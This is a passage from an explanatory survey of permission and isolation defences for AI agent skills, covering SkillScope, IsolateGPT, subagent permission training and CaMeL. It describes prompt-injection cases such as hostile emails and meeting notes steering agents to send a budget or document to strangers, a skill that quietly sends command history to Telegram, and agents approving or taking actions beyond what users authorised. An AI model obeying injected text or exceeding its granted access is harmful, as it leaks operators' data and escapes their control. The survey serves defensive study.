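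A SkillGuard manifest could also ban writes to the skill folder, but for a script the ban would rely on the second model's prediction. If the folder is read-only, the kernel blocks the write itself. Claude Code's sandbox already protects skills from shell commands in this way when the operator turns it on. A read-only folder also helps whoever writes the manifest, because the scripts that run are the ones that person reviewed, apart from anything those scripts download.

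## SkillScope: permissions limited to the current task

A SkillGuard manifest permits the same actions every time the agent uses a skill. It has to cover every request the skill supports, so it allows more than simpler requests need. If a skill sometimes sends reports to a server, its manifest must always permit sending them, even when the user only wants to read a report on screen.

*SkillScope* presents a research system from Sun Yat-sen University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that sets a skill's limits according to each request. Its main example is a repository assistant, a skill that analyses the history of a software project. One user asks for an analysis with the necessary context and wants the report sent to the address in the skill's settings, while another asks only for a local summary of risky recent changes. In both cases, the skill collects files from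 the computer, including some that may contain secret keys, reads recently used commands, and sends the report out.

SkillScope treats collecting context and sending the report as legitimate for the user who wanted to share it. For the user who wanted only a local summary, the skill just needs to read the recent changes and write about them, so anything else it does is excessive. Both users have the same package, so a registry scan can't give a single verdict that suits both.

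The researchers also found a real skill with this problem. It tracks and charts a person's periods of concentrated work. When someone asks to see the chart, the skill's instructions also have the agent collect network settings and command history and send them with the report to a recipient on the messaging service Telegram.

### Authority and necessity

SkillScope judges an action in the context of one request. Let $\sigma$ be the skill, $p$ the user's request and $a$ an action the agent takes while using the skill. $\mathrm{Auth}_p(a)$ means that the request authorises the action, including the data it uses, where the data goes and any side effects. $\mathrm{Unnec}_\sigma(a,p)$ means that the task still succeeds without the action. The action is over-privileged if

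$$\neg\mathrm{Auth}_p(a)\ \lor\ \mathrm{Unnec}_\sigma(a,p)$$

An action is over-privileged if the user didn't authorise it or the task didn't need it. The rule applies only to actions that could matter for security or privacy, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes.

| | Task fails without the action | Task succeeds without the action |
|---|---|---|
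| **Request authorises it** | Acceptable | Over-privileged |
| **Request doesn't authorise it** | Over-privileged | Over-privileged |

The rule is strict, mostly for good reason. Reading a secret key may be the only way to finish a job, but that doesn't mean the user agreed to it. A user may also let a skill read a whole project when it only needs the recent changes.

To define necessity, let $\tau$ be the sequence of actions in an ordinary run and $\tau'$ the sequence when the skill runs without $a$. The action is unnecessary if the second run keeps the core steps that the request calls for and still achieves the user's goal:

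$$\mathrm{Unnec}_\sigma(a,p)\iff\mathrm{CorePres}_p(\tau,\tau')\land\mathrm{GoalSat}_p(\tau,\tau')$$

Under this definition, useful precautions can count as unnecessary. If a skill saves a backup before it edits a file, the backup is unnecessary because the edit would work just as well without it, though many operators would still want one.

Another difficulty arises when two actions can replace each other. Suppose the repository assistant reads the project's history from both the local copy and an online service. The task still succeeds if either read is removed, so testing them separately marks both as unnecessary, but the task fails if both are removed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines a related problem in the permissions that online services offer. It points out that MiniScope, an earlier system for limiting agents' permissions, uses a cost model to choose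 among the remaining options, with no discussion of whether the best choice is unique.

### Running a skill with one action removed

SkillScope first turns the skill into a graph of what the skill can do. Each action becomes a node with an operation and an object, so an instruction to sync a report to a server becomes "send, report". Other nodes represent conditions. The links show the order of steps, the movement of data, and the points where an instruction starts a script or uses its result. SkillScope uses fixed rules and a language model to read SKILL.md, and it analyses the scripts' code structure so that the graph includes what happens inside them.

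A language model then compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and flags any that might be excessive. It also flags actions, such as sending a report, that are acceptable for some requests but not others. This step is meant to miss very few over-privileged actions. In the researchers' test, it flagged 281 of 289, along with 129 harmless actions.

For each suspicious action, SkillScope finds the paths through the graph that lead to it and has a model write a user request for each path. If the request needs a file or a project to work on, SkillScope creates a small artificial one. In the test, it triggered 249 of 261 paths this way.

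SkillScope then runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the suspicious action removed. If the action is an instruction, SkillScope deletes that step. If it is part of a script, SkillScope makes it do nothing but leaves the surrounding code in place, so that the removal itself doesn't break the script. In the example of the local summary, the run without sending still produces the summary, so sending was unnecessary.

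A language model judges whether the request authorised the action, whether the core steps survived and whether the user got what they asked for. *Aletheia* (2026) uses a similar removal test for permissions requested by a software project's written rules for coding agents, but it withholds the permission with a sandbox and checks the result with functional tests. Where they exist, functional tests are more repeatable than a model's judgements. They are less useful for outputs such as written summaries, and they don't show whether the user authorised an action.

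### Accuracy on 200 labelled skills

The researchers labelled 200 marketplace skills by hand, half of them with over-privileged actions and half without. SkillScope correctly flagged 95 of the over-privileged skills, missed 5, and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were really over-privileged, was $95/101$, or 94.06%. Its recall, the share of over-privileged skills that it flagged, was 95%. The F1 score combines the two:

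$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=94.53\%$$

Running the skills made a large difference to the F1 score, which fell to 79.22% when the researchers replaced the two runs with a model that only read the skill and judged whether each action was necessary. The best of six existing scanners scored 86.87%, but most such tools look for malicious skills, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

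A skill counts as over-privileged if it has even one bad action for one request, so some mistakes don't show up in the skill-level score. The labelled set also contains 737 pairs of an action and a request. SkillScope caught 472 of the 507 over-privileged pairs but wrongly flagged 33 of the 230 acceptable ones, about one in seven. With the weakest of the four models tested as judge, it wrongly flagged 70.

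### How common over-privilege is in public skills

The researchers then ran SkillScope on 68,312 public skills. It found suspicious actions in 8,328 and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or about 9.6% of all the skills tested. An earlier version of the paper, which defined over-privilege by necessity alone, reported 7,039 over-privileged skills.

The error rate in the labelled test could cast serious doubt on this figure. SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless skills there, and at that rate it would flag about 4,100 skills in a collection this size even if none were over-privileged. The researchers therefore checked 300 of the confirmed skills by hand. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they found that the evidence supported about 94% of the verdicts. Both results can be right if typical harmless skills are easier to clear than those in the labelled set, which the researchers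 chose to include many kinds of risky operation.

The reviewers who checked SkillScope's findings worked from its own evidence and explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also didn't examine skills that SkillScope had cleared, so they couldn't estimate how many over-privileged skills it missed. Even so, over-privilege is clearly common, and a figure of several thousand skills seems reasonable.

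It is harder to say how often users encounter over-privilege. SkillScope confirmed it in 7,033 of the 16,743 requests it generated (42%), but it generated only requests that could lead to a suspicious action, and real users may rarely make some of those requests.

In 84% of the confirmed skills, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions, while scripts contributed in 23%. A scanner that examines only code would therefore miss most of the problem, as would a sandbox that covers scripts but not the agent's built-in tools. In 55% of the skills, the excess was unneeded operations, such as running commands, and in the rest it was collecting or exposing too much data.

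### What a rewritten skill enforces

Another user may need an over-privileged action, so SkillScope restricts the action instead of deleting it. It compares the requests that justified the action with those that didn't and writes a condition that separates them. For the skill that sends charts to Telegram, the condition is that the user explicitly asks to send or sync that report to that recipient. SkillScope then removes the action from the skill's normal path and lets the agent reach it only when the condition holds.

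How strictly SkillScope enforces the condition depends on where the action was. If the action was an instruction, SkillScope adds the condition to SKILL.md as text. The developers chose this over a keyword check because people can phrase the same request in many ways. That is a sensible reason, but it means enforcement relies on the model applying the condition correctly, with no separate program to block the action if it doesn't.

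If the action was in a script, a language model splits the script into separate parts for different tasks. In the repository assistant, one part might write a local summary and another might send it. If the summary part contains no code for sending, it can't send anything. But the choice of part depends on the agent following the rewritten SKILL.md, and the agent can still run the sending part. It may also be able to send the summary with one of its own tools.

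*SkillScope* describes all this as enforcing least privilege. That claim is too strong, because the agent itself decides whether a condition holds. SkillScope mostly makes harmful actions less likely and doesn't limit what an agent can do once it has been persuaded.

It is nevertheless quite effective at that. The researchers rewrote the 95 over-privileged skills that SkillScope had found in the labelled set and ran them again:

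| | Original skills | Rewritten skills | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged actions, counted for each request | 472 | 54 | 88.56% |
| Distinct over-privileged actions | 279 | 31 | 88.9% |
| Skills with any over-privileged action | 95 | 13 | 86.3% |

The agent completed all 249 legitimate tasks with the rewritten skills, though only 236 of the results were equivalent to the originals. When the researchers deleted the over-privileged actions instead, it completed 144. This drop is the best argument for conditions that depend on the request, since a fixed ban would have broken more than 40% of the tasks.

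The rewritten skills also prevented most of the 279 distinct actions in four commercial agents. Of these actions, 34 still occurred in Claude Code, 29 in Codex, 38 in Cursor and 27 in Trae. The necessary operations had been approved in advance in the test environment, so no permission prompt appeared when an agent ignored a condition.

The 88.56% figure covers only the actions that SkillScope detected. If the 35 it missed in the labelled set continued as before, the overall fall would be about 82%. The researchers also appear to have tested the rewritten skills on the same requests they used to write the conditions, so new requests with different wording may produce more mistakes.

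Some failures happened because other text in the skill distracted the agent from the condition. Others happened because the model that reorganised a script hadn't fully separated its functions. A clearer skill would help with the distraction, but the agent would still choose whether to follow the text.

Other research gives reason to doubt that choice. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a skill's full instructions, including its limits, and asked which tools they would use for a request. The models chose unneeded tools for 44% to 61% of requests, and *FORTIS* concluded that "stated authority limits behave like advisory text". The test was strict, because it counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, and the models only named tools without running them. SkillScope's conditions are also more specific than a general description of a skill's limits, which may be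 why agents followed them more often. But the FORTIS models did much worse when a broader tool was more convenient, and agents could break SkillScope's conditions for the same reason.

Some systems leave less of the decision to the model. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* describes one, VIGIL, that turns rules about the order of actions, their arguments and the movement of data into checks on the agent's steps. Another, SIGIL, converts a skill's written instructions into an executable program. The agent no longer has to keep track of the rules, although someone still has to make sure they are correct.

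An operator could also combine SkillScope's reorganised scripts with an exec policy, which is enforced outside the model. If sending a report is a separate command, the policy can require approval for it and let the summary run freely. The policy wouldn't cover the agent's other ways of sending data, so for purely local work the operator should also turn off the network, preferably in a sandbox that contains the whole agent. The researchers didn't test these combinations, but the limits would hold even if the model ignored the rewritten instructions.

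### Behaviour that the test doesn't reveal

SkillScope can assess only what it finds in the package or observes when it runs the skill. Like a registry scan, it can miss instructions that a skill downloads later. A malicious script could also do nothing harmful when it detects that it is running on a tiny, artificial project. A determined attacker would be most interested in these cases, which fall outside SkillScope's scope.

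The graph is similarly limited to the paths that a skill's author wrote down, but an agent often takes a different one, as it did in Taneja and Weber's tests. An agent using the repository assistant might upload the summary somewhere even though no instruction mentions it, and SkillScope would have written no condition for that action.

Skills that work with online accounts are also hard to test. SkillScope can create a sample document or imitate a simple online service, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not be able to handle complex or specialised inputs, or services that require a login. Mail skills are one example, and they are among the skills for which an excessive action can do the most harm.

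Chance can also affect the results, because an agent may act differently each time it gets the same request. If the second run fails because of an unrelated mistake, SkillScope may wrongly label the missing action as necessary. Repeating each pair of runs would reduce this problem but use more tokens. The whole process currently uses about 47,000 tokens per skill on average, which is low enough that a marketplace could run it on every new version. It would need to do so, because an update can add actions that the old conditions don't cover.

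### Requests that leave authority unclear

SkillScope's definition depends on someone being able to tell what a request authorises. In the repository example, the user's request to share a report includes the words "necessary context", and the researchers treat collecting local context as acceptable. But few users who write those words would expect the skill to collect a file of secret keys. A judge could reasonably decide either way on whether the request authorises collecting that file, and the necessity test helps only if the analysis works without it.

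The destination can be just as unclear. The researchers count "Sync the report to the configured Telegram recipient" as an explicit request to send it. That is fine if the user set the recipient, but if the skill's publisher did, the user has authorised sending the report to someone they may know nothing about. Requiring the user to confirm the actual recipient would be safer.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing details matter. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old files from a range of experiments. The agents' approval models allowed between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. In one task, the agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but the request hadn't said so, and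 the agent proposed deleting someone else's.

Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any information the agent had retrieved, so the approval models had no way to detect those violations. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. But when the researchers added a sentence stating which files or services the agent could change, the share of excessive actions approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs.

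The improvement shows that a clear limit helps, but the researchers took each sentence from the benchmark's answer key. Real operators would have to write these limits themselves and might forget one. Even a clear limit didn't always prevent approval. In one of Codex's test runs, its reviewer rated 30 moderate-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. SkillScope's definition is better here because it counts any unauthorised action as over-privileged, however little harm it might do.

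Agents tend to guess when a request is vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of 69 operations tasks while keeping the correct action the same. When agents acted, they took the correct action and nothing more 68% of the time if the request named the exact object to change, but only 9% of the time with the vaguest descriptions. The models were fairly small, so these rates may not apply to newer ones. The agents were also almost as willing to act when a mistake could affect other people's systems as when the damage would stay local.

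SkillScope sensibly requires an explicit request before the agent takes a restricted action. If a user says only "deal with the report", the agent should not send it. The user may be annoyed at having to ask again, but that is usually a smaller problem than a leaked report. But the agent still has to recognise that the request is unclear, and the tests by Ji and colleagues suggest that it often won't.

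Asking the user is another option. PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), works out permissions from the words of a request and prompts the user for permission when those words don't clearly cover an action. If someone asks an agent to add a colleague to the "necessary channels", for example, the user has to specify which channels. This avoids a guess but brings back the interruptions that automatic approval was supposed to remove. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. It also warns that manipulated text may lead an agent to request broader authority than the user intended, in which case the permission prompt itself would be too broad.

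## Running each app or skill in a separate agent

SkillScope's conditions work only if the agent follows them, because an agent that reads a rewritten skill still has all the permissions that any of its skills needs. Another design runs each skill in its own agent, with a separate model context, separate processes and fewer permissions. The mail skill's agent then can't open the operator's budget, even if the skill's text leads it to try.

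### Where to draw the boundary

Jiang and colleagues ask whether one sandbox should hold a single skill, everything in a session, or all the skills at one level of trust. Let $R_i$ be the rights that skill $i$ needs, $S$ the skills in the session, and $L_i$ the skills at the same trust level as skill $i$.

| One sandbox for each | Rights within reach of skill $i$ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Session | $\bigcup_{j\in S}R_j$ | Every skill can use every other skill's rights |
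| Trust level | $\bigcup_{j\in L_i}R_j$ | Somebody must rate each skill and keep the rating current |
| Skill | $R_i$ | More model calls, and a decision about each exchange of data |

Codex, Claude Code and NemoClaw all set the boundary around the session or something larger. This arrangement is the easiest to run because skills can share files freely.

Jiang and colleagues propose four trust tiers for skills. At the lowest tier, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it can read the instructions; at the third, it can act on them under supervision; and at the fourth, it can act without approval within set limits. A skill moves up after a period of reliable behaviour and moves down after a single safety violation. If skills in the same tier share a sandbox, a few sandboxes can serve dozens of skills. But a skill's trust level is a poor guide to which rights it needs.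 A reputable mail skill and a reputable spreadsheet skill would both reach the top tier, where each could use the other's rights. A malicious publisher could also behave well until its skill was promoted, as it could under OATS's count of clean runs.

Li and colleagues suggest choosing each skill's sandbox based on the capabilities it declares instead. That would suit a skill with narrow needs, but it would do little to contain a document skill that must read and write files throughout a project. It also requires binding declarations, which the skill format doesn't have.

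Giving each skill its own sandbox comes closest to least privilege. The extra processes add little time, since the sandboxes described earlier start in a fraction of a second. Running the model adds more, because each agent has to read its instructions, make a plan and receive enough background to do its share of the job.

The skill format already has an optional field, `context: fork`, for requesting that a skill run in a separate context. According to Li and colleagues, the specification doesn't define what the agent's software must do with it. A separate context keeps a skill's text out of the main conversation, but the skill's agent may still have access to the same files, network connection and passwords.

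### How IsolateGPT separates apps

The most thorough test of one agent per app is older than skills. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes a system with a central "hub" and a "spoke" for each app. Each spoke has its own process, language model instance and memory. The operating system limits the process's system calls, and the app can contact only its own internet domain.

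Suppose a user asks the system to email a report stored on a cloud drive:

1. A planning model in the hub reads the request and decides that the mail app will do the job with help from the drive app.
2. The hub starts the mail app's spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The mail spoke asks the hub for a way to fetch a file. It doesn't learn which app will do this.
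4. The hub returns the format for a request and for its answer, with a temporary identifier in place of the other app's name.
5. The mail spoke sends a request in that format, the hub passes it to the drive spoke, and the answer comes back the same way.

Ordinary code, not a language model, handles the messages in the hub and at the edge of each spoke. It drops any message in the wrong format, regardless of what the text says. The user must consent when a spoke asks for another app's help, when it sends the request, and when the answer returns. Users can grant permission once, for a session, or permanently, but they can't grant permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending mail.

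The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and adds a warning to the permission prompt if the plan didn't include the exchange. This prompt is better than most of those in earlier sections because the user learns that something unexpected has happened.

### Security tests

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 prompt injection attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version with all the apps in one context, both using GPT-4. They took most of the attacks from an existing benchmark and added 544 designed to steal data from the system's own memory.

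| Goal of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded without isolation | Led to a permission prompt in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse another app | 510 | 23% | 6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 34% | 15% |
| Steal data from the system's memory | 544 | 3% | 2% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last two columns measure different things. An attack on IsolateGPT succeeds only if the user approves the request. Every approval prompt in these tests carried a warning, and Wu and colleagues assumed that users refuse when they see one. Even a user who approved everything would have let through at most 7.6% of the attacks, well under half the rate without isolation. That is encouraging, but the attacks weren't designed to defeat IsolateGPT. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the hub warns about legitimate exchanges, and users would learn to ignore the warnings if false ones were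 frequent.

Isolation also prevented accidental data sharing. In one case, a user gave a medical app details of a heart operation and later booked a flight. The shared system passed the medical details to the travel app, whose description included a vague request for "personal user information". IsolateGPT asked the user for permission before sharing them, and the user could refuse.

IsolateGPT is not designed to stop attacks within a single app. If a hostile email takes over the mail app, IsolateGPT tries to stop the app from reaching the cloud drive, but the app can still misuse the mailbox. The same limit would apply to a malicious skill running in its own agent.

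### Tasks, time and cost

On 61 test queries that needed apps, IsolateGPT gave as many correct final answers as the shared system. But 40 of the queries were artificial tasks that involved typing a string of letters, using either one typing app or a separate app for each letter of the alphabet. The other 21 required apps to exchange data, and both systems got 95% of those right.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the extra time was under 30% for three quarters of all queries. That figure includes 42 queries that used no app at all. The averages differ greatly by type:

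| Type of query | Shared system | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Isolation therefore roughly doubles the time for the jobs where it matters most. With several apps, planning and retrieving memories took up nearly all the extra time. The researchers started every spoke afresh for each query, which a real product could avoid. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. Models have become faster and cheaper since then, so the ratio is more likely to still hold than the number of seconds.

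### Why skills are harder to separate

IsolateGPT's apps resembled ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, a year and a half before Anthropic introduced skills. A plugin had a list of typed operations, and its code ran on the provider's server. A skill's scripts usually run on the operator's machine, so the agent running it needs a sandbox with strict file rules as well as a separate context.

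Skills also lack the request and answer formats that IsolateGPT's channel depends on, so somebody would have to write those formats. Wu and colleagues assume that an app store reviews them before publishing an app. Some skills don't suit separation. For example, a skill that describes a company's writing style is useful only if the agent writing the document can read it.

### Learning permissions from skills

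If a main agent starts a subagent for each part of a job, something has to decide what each subagent may use, and main agents do this badly. In *ClawArena-Team*, Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as managers of subagents in 41 office and research scenarios. Even with Claude Fable 5, the model that did best on this measure, subagents opened an average of only 49.2% of the files they were given access to. The extra access didn't help the managers complete more tasks.

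*From Procedures to Permissions*, from November 2026, uses skills to train a main agent to grant its subagents less access. A record of a finished job shows which files a subagent opened, but not which it needed. A skill can help show what was needed because it describes the steps of a job, often with the tools and files for each.

The method has four stages:

1. A language model, GLM-5.2, reads a skill and invents a task for it, with input files and a procedure of 5 to 12 steps. Some tasks include protected files that the main agent must delegate to a subagent. For those steps, the procedure lists the smallest set of files and tools the subagent needs.
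2. An agent carries out the task with the procedure in front of it and grants permissions accordingly.
3. A second session of the model, which doesn't see the procedure, judges the result. It checks that the work is correct, that the main agent left protected files alone, that it really ran the skill and that the record reads naturally.
4. The researchers remove the procedure and train a smaller model on the records that passed.

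Of 4,413 records, 2,871 passed. A different model, GPT-6 Sol, agreed with the judge on 91 of 100 sampled records. In 129 of the rejected records, the main agent accessed protected files. In one, it properly delegated reading a configuration file, then opened the same file itself by running a command.

The researchers trained two Qwen models and tested them on ClawArena-Team. They compared the results with models trained on equal amounts of data from two public collections, Chain-of-Agents (on collaboration) and ToolMind (on tool use). They also left out parts of their own method. The results for the larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, were:

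| Training | Granted files that subagents opened | Granted tools that subagents used | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 35.4% | 59.9% | 45.0% |
| Full method | 59.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| Full method without the procedure | 38.3% | 63.6% | 53.5% |
| Full method without the judge | 30.5% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Full method without the permissions in the records | 27.0% | 50.9% | 40.7% |
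| Chain-of-Agents data | 22.4% | 55.2% | 48.1% |
| ToolMind data | 24.1% | 42.3% | 46.5% |

The improvement is large enough that a fairly small model outperforms Claude Fable 5 on file access, though not on completed tasks. Still, about 40% of the files in a typical grant went unused.

### Excess and missing permissions

A grant can be wrong in two ways. If $G$ is the set of permissions granted and $N$ the set the job needs, the error rates are

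$$\text{excess}=\frac{|G\setminus N|}{|G|},\qquad \text{missing}=\frac{|N\setminus G|}{|N|}$$

ClawArena-Team's score is $|U|/|G|$, where $G$ is the access granted to the subagent and $U$ is the part it used. The score doesn't exactly measure either excess or missing access. A subagent that opens every file it was granted gets a perfect score, even if it didn't need some of them. A subagent that needed two files but received and opened only one also gets a perfect score.

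*From Procedures to Permissions* gives no separate rate for missing permissions. The rise in completed tasks suggests that the trained model didn't achieve its precision by withholding permissions its subagents needed, but tasks also fail for other reasons. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, use a more direct test, AuthBench, in which a model must state which files a task needs to read, write or execute. A test like this would show whether the training reduces both unneeded and missing permissions.

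The method also relies on the main agent to choose the permissions when it delegates. Software then enforces that choice, so the skill itself doesn't become an enforceable policy. None of these tests included a malicious skill. An attacker could write a skill that says a simple step needs the operator's whole home folder, and a main agent trained to find permissions in procedures could well accept that. The operator should therefore set an upper limit that no skill can raise.

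### A mail skill and a spreadsheet skill

Suppose an operator asks for the invoices in this week's mail to be added to a budget spreadsheet. A central program starts two agents:

| | Mail agent | Spreadsheet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Mail skill | Spreadsheet skill |
| Operator's files | None | The budget |
| Online access | Reading the mailbox | None |
| Receives from the other agent | Start and end dates | Supplier, date and amount of each invoice |

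The spreadsheet agent requests the week's invoices. The central program checks that the request contains two dates and passes it to the mail agent, which returns a list of invoices. The program checks the list's format. The operator then sees the list and approves the transfer. Neither the two agents nor the model that planned the job can approve it.

Suppose an email contains hidden text telling the agent to send the budget to a stranger. A single agent with both skills could do so. With separate agents, the mail agent has neither the budget nor permission to send it. It could request the budget through the channel, but the plan doesn't include that transfer, so the operator would get a warning. The central program could also refuse any transfer outside the plan, which would be safer than relying on the operator.

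The sender can still submit a false invoice. An amount of 9,000 passes the same format check as 900, and the operator may not notice the difference in a long list. The supplier's name is also a risk because it is free text and could contain an instruction to the spreadsheet agent. The program can reduce this risk by accepting only names already in the budget and asking about new ones. If an instruction gets through, the spreadsheet agent can damage the budget but can't send it anywhere.

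### When both agents use the same account

This protection depends on the budget being a local file. If the spreadsheet is online, its agent needs network access and a credential, such as an access token, to present to the online service. Many people keep their mail and documents in one account. If both agents inherit a token for the whole account, the spreadsheet agent can read the mail directly from the service, and the mail agent can fetch the budget. Neither has to use the controlled channel, so the operator never sees a request.

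Separate processes don't help here, and IsolateGPT's limit of one internet domain per app may not either. Microsoft Graph, for example, gives programs access to both mail and spreadsheets at the same address. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a blog post on the software vendor Permit.io's site, adds that agents can get authority from command-line tools and browser sessions where the operator has already logged in. An agent given a carefully chosen token may therefore still be able to use a broader one.

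*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, starts from the principle that delegation may copy or narrow a user's authority but never widen it. That is a sound minimum, but it doesn't keep subagents separate, because it allows copying. If the main agent has a token for the user's whole account and gives each subagent a copy, it has followed the principle, but every subagent has full access to the account.

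The mail agent should instead have a token that can only read mail, and the spreadsheet agent one that can only edit spreadsheets, preferably just the budget. Online services limit how narrow an operator can make these tokens. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth, the usual system for such tokens, grants permission for a kind of operation, such as transferring money, rather than for the particular transfer the user wanted. A token for sending mail likewise covers more than the one message a task requires.

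A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* finds more than one minimal set for about 30% to 33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks it examined and 3.2% of the Google ones. These sets always permit different operations, so somebody has to decide which extra access is less harmful.

A subagent can also inherit sensitive information through its context. *When Child Inherits* (2026) distinguishes between subagents that receive all, a selected part or none of the parent's memory. The mail agent needs only the dates, but if it receives the whole conversation, it may also receive budget figures or a password the operator typed earlier. Passing narrow rights between products is even harder. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem how to carry delegated rights across models, tools and services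 without resorting to ambient credentials.

### When the parent agent believes its subagents

In many systems, the central component is also an agent, and it reads whatever its subagents return. Suppose a hostile email leads the mail agent to return the invoices with a note saying that the operator wants the budget sent to a new accountant. The central agent never read the email, but if it treats the note as an instruction, it may send the budget using its own rights, which include everything it could have granted to either subagent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which a subagent names the recipient.

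Li and colleagues list this kind of spread between agents as a threat, although they found no documented case involving skills. They recommend that agents give one another's messages no more authority than a user's. That isn't strict enough for the mail agent's note. A user may well ask for the budget to be sent, so a note with a user's authority could get it sent. The parent should treat a subagent's reply as data with no authority.

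IsolateGPT mostly avoids the problem because ordinary code passes the messages between apps. One possible gap is the hub's record of its exchanges with users and apps. A language model summarises this record, and the planning model reads the summary before later jobs. Text from a malicious app could presumably reach the planner this way, and the planner's judgement triggers the warnings. Keeping app output out of the planner's memory would close the gap but make the system worse at follow-up requests.

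Mistakes can have the same effect without an attacker. MasDrift looks for cases where a user's limit is lost as agents restate a task to one another. For example, an operator might ask for a draft reply to a supplier, and the parent agent might tell the mail agent to "handle the reply". If the mail agent can send mail, the supplier may receive a message the operator never approved. Giving the mail agent its own token that allows drafting but not sending would prevent this, if the mail service offers one.

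The two weaknesses combine as follows:

| | Parent treats replies as data | Parent follows instructions in replies |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate, narrow credentials** | A hostile email can misuse the mail agent's own rights or supply false invoices | It may also be able to use the parent's rights |
| **One shared account** | It can reach the online budget directly | It can reach the online budget directly and may also use the parent's rights |

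Even in the best case, the central program checks an invoice list only when the list passes from one agent to the other. Once the rows are in the budget, nothing marks them as coming from a stranger's email, so a later job may treat them as the operator's own figures. Preventing that would require rules that stay attached to the data.

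## CaMeL: limiting what untrusted data can cause

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, attaches rules of this kind to data. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume hostile text will sometimes mislead a model, and they limit what can happen as a result. One model plans the work before any model reads untrusted material, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data came from before a tool uses it.

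### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's April 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison, 2025). A planner receives the operator's request and can use tools, while a reader handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's answers by name, such as "email summary 1", and never sees their contents.

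This prevents a hostile email from choosing tool calls, but the DeepMind paper describes a gap. If an operator asks the agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the reader has to extract the address. Hostile text in the notes could make the reader return an attacker's address instead. The planner would then send the document to the attacker without having read the hostile text.

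CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter between them:

1. The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It knows the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not what the tools will return.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step depends on untrusted text, the program calls the reader, which returns a value such as an address or a summary.
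3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the operator.

CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, although they describe data instead of granting rights.

The checks don't use a language model, which Willison considers the design's main strength. He argues that a filter catching 99% of attacks is of little use in security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

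### A summary for Alice

Suppose an operator asks an agent to summarise the notes from Monday's meeting and email the summary to Alice. The planner might write this program:

```
notes = read_document("Monday meeting")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(recipient="Alice", body=summary)
```

Several people can edit the notes, and one of them has added a sentence telling the agent to send a copy to Bob. That sentence may influence the reader, but the reader can only return a summary. The program's only step that sends mail takes its recipient from the operator's request.

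| What hostile text in the notes tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the summary, for example by leaving out a decision | Possible |
| Have the agent send Bob a copy | The program has no step that does this |
| Supply a false address, if the operator asked the agent to find Alice's address in the notes | The interpreter refuses or asks the operator |
| Use the summary to persuade Alice to forward it | Possible |

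The policy matters in the third row. The address is labeled as coming from the notes, so the interpreter doesn't treat it like one from the operator's contacts. A policy can also block sending the summary to anyone who isn't allowed to read the notes.

CaMeL, like any monitor that observes a single run, can't determine whether a message reveals a secret, so it treats anything computed from the notes as if it may contain everything in them. The summary keeps the notes' restrictions even if it says only that the meeting took place.

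### What the tests found

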